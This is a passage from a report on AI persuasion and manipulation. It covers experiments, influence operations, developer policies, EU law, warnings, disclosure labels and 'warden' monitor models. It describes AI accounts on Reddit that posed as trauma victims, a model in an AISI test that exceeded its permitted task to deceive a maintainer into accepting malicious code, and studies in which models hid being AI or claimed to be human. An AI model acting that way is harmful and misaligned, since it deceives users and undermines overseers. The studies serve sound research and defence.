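The cost of getting people's attention also limits how much money AI can save. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used simulations to estimate the cost of changing one voter's mind, including the cost of reaching people. The estimate was $48 to $74 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, though this could change if models improved or if it became easier to get large numbers of people to talk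 to them.

Their estimate predates the contests in which AI beat expert persuaders. If a newer model changed twice as many minds per conversation and reaching people cost the same, the cost per persuaded voter would halve, to between $24 and $37. A campaign would have good reason to switch to AI at that price, but it would still have to find people to listen.

### Effect times reach

The average effect on a population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each of them. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply. If each of those 17,000 people moves by the full 12.9 points measured in the laboratory, the average shift across all million voters is 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.22 points on the 0 to 100 scale.

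| Scenario | Share reached | Effect on each person reached | Average effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts, all who reply are persuaded as in the laboratory | 1.7% | 12.9 points | 0.22 points |
| The same, with human persuaders | 1.7% | 7.3 points | 0.12 points |
| AI texts, only those who stay for an hour are persuaded | 0.26% | 12.9 points | 0.03 points |
| AI texts, ten months later | 1.7% | 1.9 points | 0.03 points |
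| A popular assistant with a slight slant | 30% | 1 point | 0.30 points |

The third row assumes that 15% of those who reply stay for an hour. The last row uses invented figures for both reach and effect, as an illustration. The figures in the texting rows are probably too high, because people who answer a campaign's message may already support it, and the other side sends messages too.

On these assumptions, replacing human persuaders with AI would gain the campaign about 0.1 points, while doubling the reply rate would gain it more than 0.2. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise argue that, in digital media generally, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness. AI could still increase reach, because a campaign can afford to have a model answer every reply even when it could not afford staff to do so.

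The calculation also helps to judge Tadepalli's evidence from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. This counts against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a shift of a few tenths of a point, which a four-point polling error would hide. Advertisements also can't answer objections, so their failure is weak evidence about conversations with AI.

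The slanted assistant has the largest average effect in the table, even though it barely moves each person. It doesn't have to win people's attention, because the user starts the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and that some of them ask about politics. Even if every campaign had equal access to such a system, its supplier could gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also spread influence more widely by helping small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals.

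People also return to an assistant, and each new conversation could renew a fading effect. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 1 point and a third of any effect survives to the next month, as in the election experiments. The total just after each conversation would approach 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5 points. Repetition would then maintain the influence but add little to it. If part of each effect never faded, the total would keep growing. No experiment described here has tested months of repeated persuasion.

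A slant in a popular assistant is easier to detect than one in a campaign's private messages, because journalists, rivals and researchers can ask the assistant the same question and compare the answers. This works only if the assistant answers them as it answers everyone else.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, used a language model to pick the best, and posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts.

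The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the paper reporting the results was withdrawn from public view.

The known results suggest that the accounts were persuasive. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view, and Linch reports that the AI accounts did better than about 98% of human users. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments in the style of the same forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests may underestimate what models can do, partly because ethical researchers don't let models lie about who they are. However, the first figure is based on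 changed minds and the second on rated quality, and people who post on this forum have asked to hear the other side.

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the tactics in all 1,532 of them:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the user | 93.3% |
| Citing outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
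| Claiming authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referring to the user's identity or background | 46.1% |
| Vivid or easily remembered examples that can distort judgement | 43.8% |
| Claiming an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma | 42.9% |

The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Compared with human replies on the forum, the accounts' replies appealed to authority more often, were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on experience.

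Every claim by an AI to have lived through something is a lie, but a fact-checker would struggle to catch it because nobody can look up the personal history behind an anonymous account. The vivid examples are closer to half-truths, like the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor.

These counts show how often the accounts used each tactic, but not which tactics changed anyone's mind or whether an honest version would have been less persuasive. At least some of the accounts had also been told to disregard ethical considerations, so the figures are better evidence of what an unscrupulous operator can get from a model than of how chatbots normally behave.

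### Influence operations

The Reddit accounts operated for four months, and the moderators learned about them from the people who ran them. An operator with something to hide would not have told the moderators. AI persuasion could therefore go unnoticed, which is the main difficulty with Tadepalli's argument that it can't be having much effect because nobody sees it.

Developers and governments publish some of what they find. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Hackenburg and colleagues say that political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly go beyond bulk posting and use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Their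 sources include a September 2026 threat report from Anthropic.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists further examples in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Extremist groups have used AI to expand recruitment, and people running influence campaigns have used it to produce material quickly in many languages. AISI cautions that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

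Published cases could understate or overstate how effective these operations are. Developers can report only the operations they detect, and clumsy ones are probably easier to detect. But developers have more reason to publicise striking cases than dull ones. An operation that changed many minds should also eventually show up in surveys, sales or votes. Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of such evidence than to the experiments, while acknowledging some notable exceptions.

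Mass opinion is also the target for which reach matters most, but some deceptions need to convince only one person. According to AISI, state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies, which only requires convincing a recruiter. In the summer of 2026, during one of AISI's own tests, a model went beyond its permitted task of solving a cybersecurity challenge and used deceptive social tactics to try to get the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code.

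## What developers test and restrict, and what the law forbids

Investigators usually discover an influence operation after it has begun. Developers can act earlier by testing a model for manipulation before release and training it to refuse some requests. European Union law also bans certain manipulative uses of AI. All of these safeguards work better against threats and lies than against half-truths.

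### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements. After participants gave an initial view, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

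- One group read information cards that favoured one side.
- Another chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The remaining group also chatted with a Gemini that had a hidden goal, but here the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics, which they call cues.

The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side ended up on the side that the cards or the model favoured:

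| Subject | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policies and investments, Gemini changed more minds than the cards did. On supplements, it did so only when the researchers told it to manipulate people. Participants found it repetitive about supplements, and the supplement cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. These percentages show little about how far people moved, since going from 49 to 51 on the scale counts as much as going from 10 to 90.

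Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 40% of the people who discussed a policy with Gemini agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. Donations and supplement purchases did not clearly change.

A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, including exaggeration of real dangers
- blaming or maligning a group of people
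- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own memory or judgement
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal. Asking for manipulation more than tripled the share of replies with a cue, but it made no clear difference to how many people changed their minds on public policy.

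Some cues may even have been counterproductive. Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and Gemini may, for example, have appealed to fear because people were already resisting.

The eight cues do not include the selective use of true facts, so a chatbot that told patients "99.97% of users are unaffected" would score zero. "The drug triples the risk" might count as an appeal to fear, so the method is more likely to detect an alarming half-truth than a reassuring one. El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list of techniques included cherry-picking, but Akbulut and colleagues counted only the cues that outside experts considered most important.

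The cards were one-sided too, so comparing Gemini with them shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The comparison doesn't show how much one-sided facts mislead people who would otherwise have read a fair summary, either. Many participants did not seem to notice the slant. When Gemini was secretly promoting one side of a policy, participants gave it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective.

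The cue counts also depend on the model that judged them. That model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Results in India often differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a test in one country may not predict what happens in another. The study had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether Gemini manipulates people better than a person would.

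### Two requests for one-sided writing

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Suppose a student preparing for a classroom debate asks a model for a one-sided essay in favour of raising the state pension age, and a clinic asks for a leaflet that omits a treatment's known serious risk so that fewer patients will refuse it. Both want selected facts, but the debate audience expects to hear one side, while patients expect to learn about the risks.

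Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should not create false impressions, whether by lying or through technically true statements and selective emphasis. The constitution doesn't count a persuasive essay as dishonest, because a user who asks for one knows that Claude is not giving its own view.

The leaflet is a less obvious case, because these honesty rules concern what Claude itself asserts to the people it talks to. The clinic already knows about the risk, so Claude would not be deceiving it. Whether Claude should help depends on the constitution's rules about harm, and the danger to patients is a strong reason to refuse. If Claude were answering patients directly, leaving out the risk would break the honesty rules.

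OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI also tells its models to be objective by default and not to steer users with an agenda. Businesses that build on the models can give them a role or a style but, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, may not make a model pretend to be neutral while it secretly promotes something. The essay is compatible with these rules because the student chose which side to argue. The leaflet conflicts with the specification's aim of not facilitating harm.

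Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI bars users from fraud and other deceptive actions, including misleading claims about harmful health practices. It doesn't rule out the essay, but it gives Google grounds to object to the leaflet.

A dishonest clinic would probably not tell the model its purpose. It could supply three accurate facts and ask for a short, reassuring leaflet. The request would not show what the clinic had left out, or whether patients would receive a full list of side effects separately.

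Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the specification as partly a target, and OpenAI does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly. GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories suggest that training can make models follow such rules, at least for blatant requests.

### The cost of refusing too much

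Many people have good reasons to ask a model for persuasive writing. Defence lawyers have to make the best case for their clients. Charities need appeals, and health services need leaflets that persuade people to get vaccinated or stop smoking. In the conspiracy experiments, persuasion also led people to give up unlikely beliefs.

Even a fairly accurate filter can block many honest requests when dishonest ones are rare. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 requests for persuasive writing come from people who want to hide a serious risk. A filter that stops 90% of these and wrongly refuses 5% of the others would block 45 harmful requests and about 500 legitimate ones, or about 11 legitimate requests for each harmful one. That many wrongful refusals may be justified if the harm is a patient's death, but probably not if it is a misleading restaurant review.

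OpenAI gives considerable weight to what people lose when a model refuses. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorses "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Instead of having a model refuse, developers can also let it argue using only true statements, but this would stop the clinic's lies and not its omissions.

### Persuasion in companies' safety frameworks

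Companies cover dangers serious enough to delay or prevent a model's release in separate documents, usually called safety frameworks. In the first version of its framework, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI autonomy, and graded each danger from low to critical. A model would reach the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

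The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion and tracked three areas: biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would instead handle persuasion through measures including the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

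The revised framework's criteria help explain the decision. OpenAI would track a capability only if the danger was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A slow change in public opinion, spread over millions of conversations, fits these criteria poorly even if it does great harm.

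The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of dangers for further research. He takes OpenAI to believe that the risks are "mundane and reversible", and doubts they will remain so. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

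OpenAI's approach makes some sense, since most of the misuse it has reported is ordinary and investigators can shut down accounts. But when a safety framework tracks a capability, the company has to measure it before release. Since April 2025, models have out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations. Those results strengthen the case for continuing to measure persuasion, though they don't establish a danger on the scale that OpenAI's definition requires.

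In August 2026, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework again, for other reasons, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework, which does not track persuasion.

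Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no threshold for persuasion in its 2025 versions. Google moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a company representative as saying that Google had developed new tests for this danger, some with human participants.

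The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The framework gives no numbers for these criteria, so a result such as Gemini's 62% on investments doesn't by itself show whether a model has reached the threshold.

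Google also sets an earlier alert level, at which staff assess how close the model is to the threshold and plan a response. If a model reaches the threshold, Google has to develop safeguards, which might include further training, monitoring and checks on users' identities. It must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body has to approve it before outsiders can use the model.

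That body may consider what other companies' models can already do. If a rival's model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's adds less danger. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company reasons the same way, one careless release could make all the later ones easier to justify.

Google classes harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone with bad intentions exploits the model. This fits a fraudster or a covert influence campaign, but fits less well when a popular assistant's own supplier has given it a slight slant. That case had the largest average effect in the earlier comparison of reach.

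### What Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the originally proposed ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. The final text also covers unintended harmful effects.

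The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
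4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm.

The condition on techniques can cover half-truths. The Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting "false or misleading information", and notes that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions. No human needs to have intended the deception. The Commission mentions in its guidelines that a system could learn manipulation from its training data or from reinforcement learning on human feedback. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to mislead their judges through the second kind of training.

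A chatbot's accidental errors will often fall outside the ban, especially if its provider has warned users about its limitations and built in safeguards. That defence is weaker if the provider intends the system for a sensitive field such as health or elections. The ban also does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as being open about its aims, giving relevant and accurate information, and helping people evaluate that information.

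A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission advises authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that authorities must assess each case individually and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this regulation delayed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems until 2027 and 2028 but left the ban on manipulation in force. The regulation also added two prohibitions that concern sexual imagery rather than persuasion. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation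 on AI* (2026).

### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code for AI models that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and signatories must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

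The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It focuses particularly on long conversations and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Signatories must evaluate the risk, decide in advance how much is acceptable, and report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. OpenAI must therefore consider manipulation under the code, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

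Signing is optional, but developers must meet the AI Act's duties for these models, which began to apply in August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power from August 2026 to fine developers who breach them. Orrick says the Digital Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

The code can cover half-truths because its description of manipulation does not require false statements. However, it largely lets developers choose their own tests. A company that counted only cues like Google's eight could report a low rate of manipulation for a model that misled people with accurate facts.

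### A half-truth about a drug

Suppose a drug company's chatbot tells a million people that 99.97% of users are unaffected by a serious side effect, without adding that the figure for non-users is 99.99%. Of those people, 80% decide to take the drug, but only 75% would have done so if they had heard both figures. The omission leads 50,000 more people to take the drug. Because the drug causes two extra cases per 10,000 users each year, about ten more people a year will suffer the side effect.

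The company is using an AI system, and the technique is at least arguably deceptive. It is harder to prove that the half-truth distorted behaviour, because most people would have taken the drug anyway, and nobody can tell from the chat logs which 50,000 would have refused.

An experiment could provide evidence by randomly assigning people to see either the half-truth or both figures. With 2,000 people in each group, a 5-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8 points. The law doesn't require proof that the distortion has already happened, so a result like this might be enough. A paired test like the one in JANUS could show that the company's system prompt slanted the answer, but not that the slant changed anyone's decision.

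The requirement of significant harm is another obstacle. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage is reversible. A regulator could point to ten serious illnesses a year. The company could reply that the drug added only a 1-in-5,000 risk for each user, and that the guidelines require the effects on individuals to be significant in every case. Both arguments have some support in the guidelines.

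If the half-truth were about politics, the ban would be even harder to apply. The main harms in the guidelines are physical, psychological and financial, and wider harm to society appears mostly as something that can accompany them. A chatbot that used selected facts to move a million voters by one point might cause none of these harms to any particular voter. The code of practice fits this case better because it covers influence on large populations, but it governs how developers assess and reduce risks and gives a misled voter no direct remedy.

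Ordinary consumer law may be the greater threat to the drug company. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's purchasing decision, even if they cause no significant harm. A regulator could use it against the 99.97% claim without showing that anyone fell ill.

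## Warnings, corrections and other protection for the reader

If a regulator acts against the drug company, many patients will probably have read the 99.97% figure already. Warnings before a conversation, or comments during it, can reach people sooner. Several of these reduce how much a chatbot changes people's minds, but few help people tell a misleading argument from a fair one.

### A four-sentence warning

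Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that takes a few seconds to read. Participants learned that language models can make honest mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue".

In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Some people in the second experiment also saw a specific warning that revealed which side the researchers had told the AI to argue.

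| Warning | Reduction in the shift, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General, first experiment | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| General, second experiment | 3.2 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| General and specific, second experiment | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the shift in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Their other figures suggest a smaller effect, with an average reduction of 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift among people who saw no warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 points could be anywhere from 0.5 to 16.3. It is therefore safer to say that warnings reduced the shift by between a quarter and a half.

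Telling people which side the AI was on added no detectable protection beyond the general warning, although the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points. If the general warning does work about as well, that is useful, because a school or web browser could show it without knowing what the operator had told the model.

Warnings don't always work. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had people write about social issues with an assistant that suggested one-sided ways to finish their sentences. The writers' own views moved towards that side, and warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. The same suggestions had less influence when shown as plain text, so part of the effect came from people working the assistant's views into their own writing.

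In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warned participants in a simulated medical task were less likely to pick up an AI's bias. The warning did not fully protect them, since people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone. Telling participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time.

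### Resistance to accurate arguments

Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also made people less responsive to accurate information. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. They take this as a sign that the warning was fairly well targeted. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still resist a particular chatbot that is telling them the truth.

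In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a clear drawback to a different kind of warning. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view, with instructions not to deceive or invent evidence. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed.

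The strongest version of this warning made the correction 28% less effective (95% interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had firmly held the mistaken view, 22% of those warned gave it up completely, compared with 34% of those not warned. Warned participants also wrote more and argued more. An even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased weakened the correction significantly less.

The strongest warning was itself selective. Republicans read that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had donated $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund. Both statements are true, but each group saw only the one likely to make it suspicious. A politician who disliked a chatbot's accurate answers could use the same method to discredit them.

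A warning that weakens all arguments equally can leave people worse informed. Suppose a chatbot moves people 12 points towards true claims and 8 points towards false ones, as in the earlier illustration of a truth advantage, and a warning halves both effects. The warning then makes people more accurate on average only if more than 60% of the chatbot's arguments support false claims. Below that share, people lose more accuracy by resisting arguments for true claims than they gain by resisting arguments for false ones.

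### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Lawmakers have mostly required that users know they are dealing with an AI, which is a simpler measure than a warning about motives. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied this requirement to chatbot providers since 2 August 2026.

The evidence suggests that knowing an AI wrote a message does little to make people harder to persuade. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0.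 Calling the AI an "expert" may have offset some suspicion.

Some earlier studies found that labels did matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their views in its favour.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a plainer label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for a policy by presenting facts and evidence. The researchers varied only what participants saw on the screen around the chat:

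| What participants saw | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, the chatbot's goal and its instructions | 6.3 |

The label told people almost nothing new, since 98–99% of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, and participants who saw it looked harder for flaws in the arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure made the difference, and they note that its effect may weaken as people get used to seeing it.

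Readers who are told the goal have a reason to discount both lies and half-truths. They know part of what the careful reader knew in the hundred-fact example, but the disclosure doesn't show them which claims are false or provide the missing facts.

Labels seem to work better on images than on text. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief in the claim a picture implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, so its origin matters, whereas an argument about pensions is no weaker because a machine wrote it. Labels on text could backfire. The Debrief reports a study in which AI labels made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible.

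Knowing whether the writer is an AI still matters when the deception depends on the writer's identity, as with the Reddit accounts that posed as trauma victims and the week of friendly WhatsApp messages. In those cases, an honest answer to "Are you an AI?" would expose a lie.

Models do not give that answer reliably. *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of their 3,152 responses. Other responses included questions such as "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?"

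The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. Depending on the model, 8% to 92% of replies disclosed that it was an AI. For six speech models, the range was 10% to 57%. Among the models that had disclosed this most often, adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the system prompt reduced the share to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed it almost 90% of the time with no role to play, and less than 5% of the time with this instruction.

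Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* found that all eight flagship models tested hid that they were AI when an operator told them to. Seven claimed to be human even without that instruction when the task rewarded it.

### A second model that watches the conversation

Warnings come before anyone knows what the chatbot will say. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second language model that advises the user based on the conversation itself. This "warden" reads every message but not the chatbot's private reasoning, and it can't block or change anything. After each turn, it either stays silent or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences with a suggested action.

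Each of 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant read, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee. For about half the participants, a second AI, called the warden, monitored the first. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than the first AI, Gemini 3 Flash.

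When the coding assistant asked for access to all of a user's personal files, for example, the warden pointed out that building a website didn't require that access. In the investment task, the warden told a user that the broker kept pushing one fund even though the user's sound calculations favoured another.

The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced the rate by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for the files and 38 for the business strategy. The reduction for hiring was 19 points, which could be due to chance. Nobody made the decisions without the AI, so some people might have chosen badly even if they hadn't been manipulated, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

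The warden also made mistakes. When the AI was honest, users with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. Some other errors did little harm. For instance, users who refused an honest request for a folder usually offered to share the specific files instead.

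Even a small error rate matters if most chatbots are honest. If one conversation in 100 were manipulative, a warden with the rates in this experiment would prevent about 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones in every 10,000 conversations. The two numbers would be equal only if about one conversation in five were manipulative. Wardens therefore make most sense where manipulation is common or a single mistake could do serious harm, such as when someone is about to send money to a stranger.

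A biased warden could do harm that is hard to see. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it might be more suspicious of some groups or values than of others. If it commented on weak arguments from one political party but not on equally weak ones from the other, every note could be true and would look reasonable to the user. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, so many might follow it. Researchers could look for this bias with a paired test like JANUS, by giving the warden two conversations that differ only in which side the AI supports.

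Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played the users. The AI achieved its hidden goal in 34.7% of cases without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the AI it was monitoring. Notes that explained the problem worked much better than alerts that only flagged a risk. The simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so these results are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how much a warden would help a person.

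The warden's instructions are to look for false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims and mounting pressure, and to stay silent when its concerns are speculative. They don't mention missing facts. A chatbot calmly stating that 99.97% of users are unaffected would probably not trigger a note. Participants also had the important information in front of them, such as each fund's chances of paying out. The experiment is good evidence that a warden can help people keep a sound judgement under pressure, but much weaker evidence that it can protect someone who lacks the fact they need.

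### Checking for missing context

Claim-by-claim fact-checking has the same weakness. It would catch the lie about the drug but miss both half-truths, because each leaves out a number that checking the sentence itself won't reveal.

Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their AI-written messages by hand before showing them to anyone, and the messages still moved readers by almost 10 points. This shows that a persuasive, one-sided argument can pass a fact-check. The readers were not necessarily misled, since the messages may have made a fair case.

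A check for missing context would have to start from the reader's decision instead of the speaker's sentence. For the drug, it would need to:

1. identify the decision, which is whether to take the drug;
2. list the facts that the decision depends on, including the risk with the drug, the risk without it, the seriousness of the side effect and the drug's benefits;
3. compare this list with what the patient has heard so far;
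4. find the missing figure, 99.99% for people who don't take the drug, in a source that the chatbot's operator doesn't control;
5. judge whether the figure would change the patient's impression enough to be worth mentioning.

The last step is the hardest because every statement leaves something out, and a checker that reported every omission would overwhelm the patient with detail. The checker would also have to account for what the patient already knows. Its correction could also mislead. A checker that answered the 99.97% claim with "but the drug triples the risk" would replace a reassuring half-truth with an alarming one. It could avoid this by giving both rates.

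Political arguments are even harder to check for omissions, because no short list of facts can settle a question such as whether to raise the pension age. Two honest checkers could disagree about which omissions matter, and a checker with an agenda could hide it by choosing which omissions to flag.

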